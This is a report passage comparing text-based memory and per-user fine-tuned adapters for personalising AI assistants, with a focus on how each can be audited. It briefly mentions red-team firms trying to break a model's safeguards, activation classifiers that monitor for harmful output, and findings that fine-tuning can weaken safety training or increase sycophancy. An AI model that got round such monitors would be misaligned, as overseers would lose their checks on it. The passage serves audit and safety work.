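Outsiders rarely have this material. Dash and colleagues studied memories that users had requested and donated, while Jarin and colleagues tested products using accounts for invented people. Pulipaka and colleagues modelled their system prompt on material that other outsiders had published. With these methods, researchers can show that an assistant stores sensitive facts or reveals deleted ones, but they can't tell which copy of a fact the software retrieved because they don't see the context window.

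Developers give invited auditors more access, though often briefly. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Four private firms tried to break Astra's safeguards through a special interface that showed them which safeguard had blocked a request. For memory, the equivalent would be test accounts with complete logs of what the software stored, retrieved and inserted. The accounts could belong to invented people, so the developer could share everything without exposing a real user.

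Researchers can also get real conversations by asking people for them. Jain and colleagues let their 38 participants remove any exchange from the study, and only six did, removing 14 messages in total. People who volunteer for such a study are probably less concerned about privacy than average.

### Testing an adapter

If the developer has fine-tuned an adapter for Ana, there is no entry to remove. The adapter may also change behaviour unrelated to her. OPPU's training objective, for example, does not reward the model for staying safe. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training.

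More recently, *Privacy Collapse* and *PRISM-X* show side effects on discretion and sycophancy. Neither result isolates the effect of one person's adapter. An adapter trained on 30 lentil recipes may do no harm, but the developer has to test it to find out.

If a million users each have a separate adapter, the developer has a million models to test. Asking each one 1,000 questions would take a billion answers, and the developer would have to repeat the test after every update. In practice, the developer would test a sample. If 300 randomly chosen adapters all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all adapters would fail (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%), which could still mean 10,000 faulty adapters.

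User contexts are just as numerous as adapters, and the same arithmetic applies to a sample of them. But once a developer finds a fault, it is easier to fix across accounts when the personalisation is stored as text. If notes about mistaken medical beliefs cause bad answers, the developer can search for similar notes in other accounts and change the system prompt for everyone. With adapters, the developer could search the training records, but might then have to retrain the adapters one by one.

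Personal adapters create a similar problem for safeguards that read a model's internal signals. OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor Astra's activations, the numbers passing through the model as it works, for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. It trains and tunes them separately for each model because the patterns differ. One set of classifiers can serve every user of a frozen model, but a developer using personal adapters would have to check that the classifiers still work with each adapter.

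Adapters make other parts of an audit easier. An adapter stays the same between updates, so a log that identifies its version doesn't need a copy of any retrieved notes. The developer can also easily measure an adapter's total effect by removing it. But keeping every version takes more space than keeping text. One 8-megabyte adapter a week adds up to 416 megabytes a year, while ten requests a day with 8 kilobytes of user context each add up to 29 megabytes. An old adapter is also derived from Ana's personal records, so keeping it for an audit conflicts with deletion much as keeping old notes does.

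Tracing an answer to one of her records takes longer with an adapter than with notes in the context window, because removing a note requires no training. At the speed Geyko and colleagues measured on a phone, retraining the adapter once without each of 36 records would add nearly two hours of training, and chance differences between the runs could obscure the result.

Auditors can also look for traces of the training inside the model by running the same text through it with and without the adapter and subtracting one set of activations from the other. At the first matrix that the adapter changes, the difference in output is exactly BAv, and it then spreads through the later layers. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that internal activations can carry readable traces of a model's fine-tuning. In Ana's case, such a trace might reveal a leaning towards vegetarian food without anyone reading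 her records, but it wouldn't prove that this leaning caused a particular answer. Someone who stole the adapter file might also be able to infer her diet this way.

Each route makes different audit questions easier to answer:

| Question | Text with a frozen model | Adapter for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Did personalisation change this answer? | Compare answers with and without the user context, if the developer kept it | Compare answers with and without the adapter |
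| Which fact was responsible? | Easier: remove entries and allow for joint effects | Harder: retrain without individual records |
| Can the developer reproduce an old answer? | Harder: needs a copy of the inserted text | Easier: needs the adapter's version |
| Is the model itself still safe? | Easier: one set of weights, tested with many contexts | Harder: every adapter may behave differently |
| Who else has the same problem? | Easier: search for similar notes | Harder: search training records or test other adapters |

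A developer who personalises an assistant with both stored notes and a per-user adapter has to log both and test the same request under four conditions: with both, with only the notes, with only the adapter, and with neither. For example, if Ana's notes and adapter both reflect her old diet, the assistant may still suggest lentils when she asks for a menu, even after one of the two is removed.
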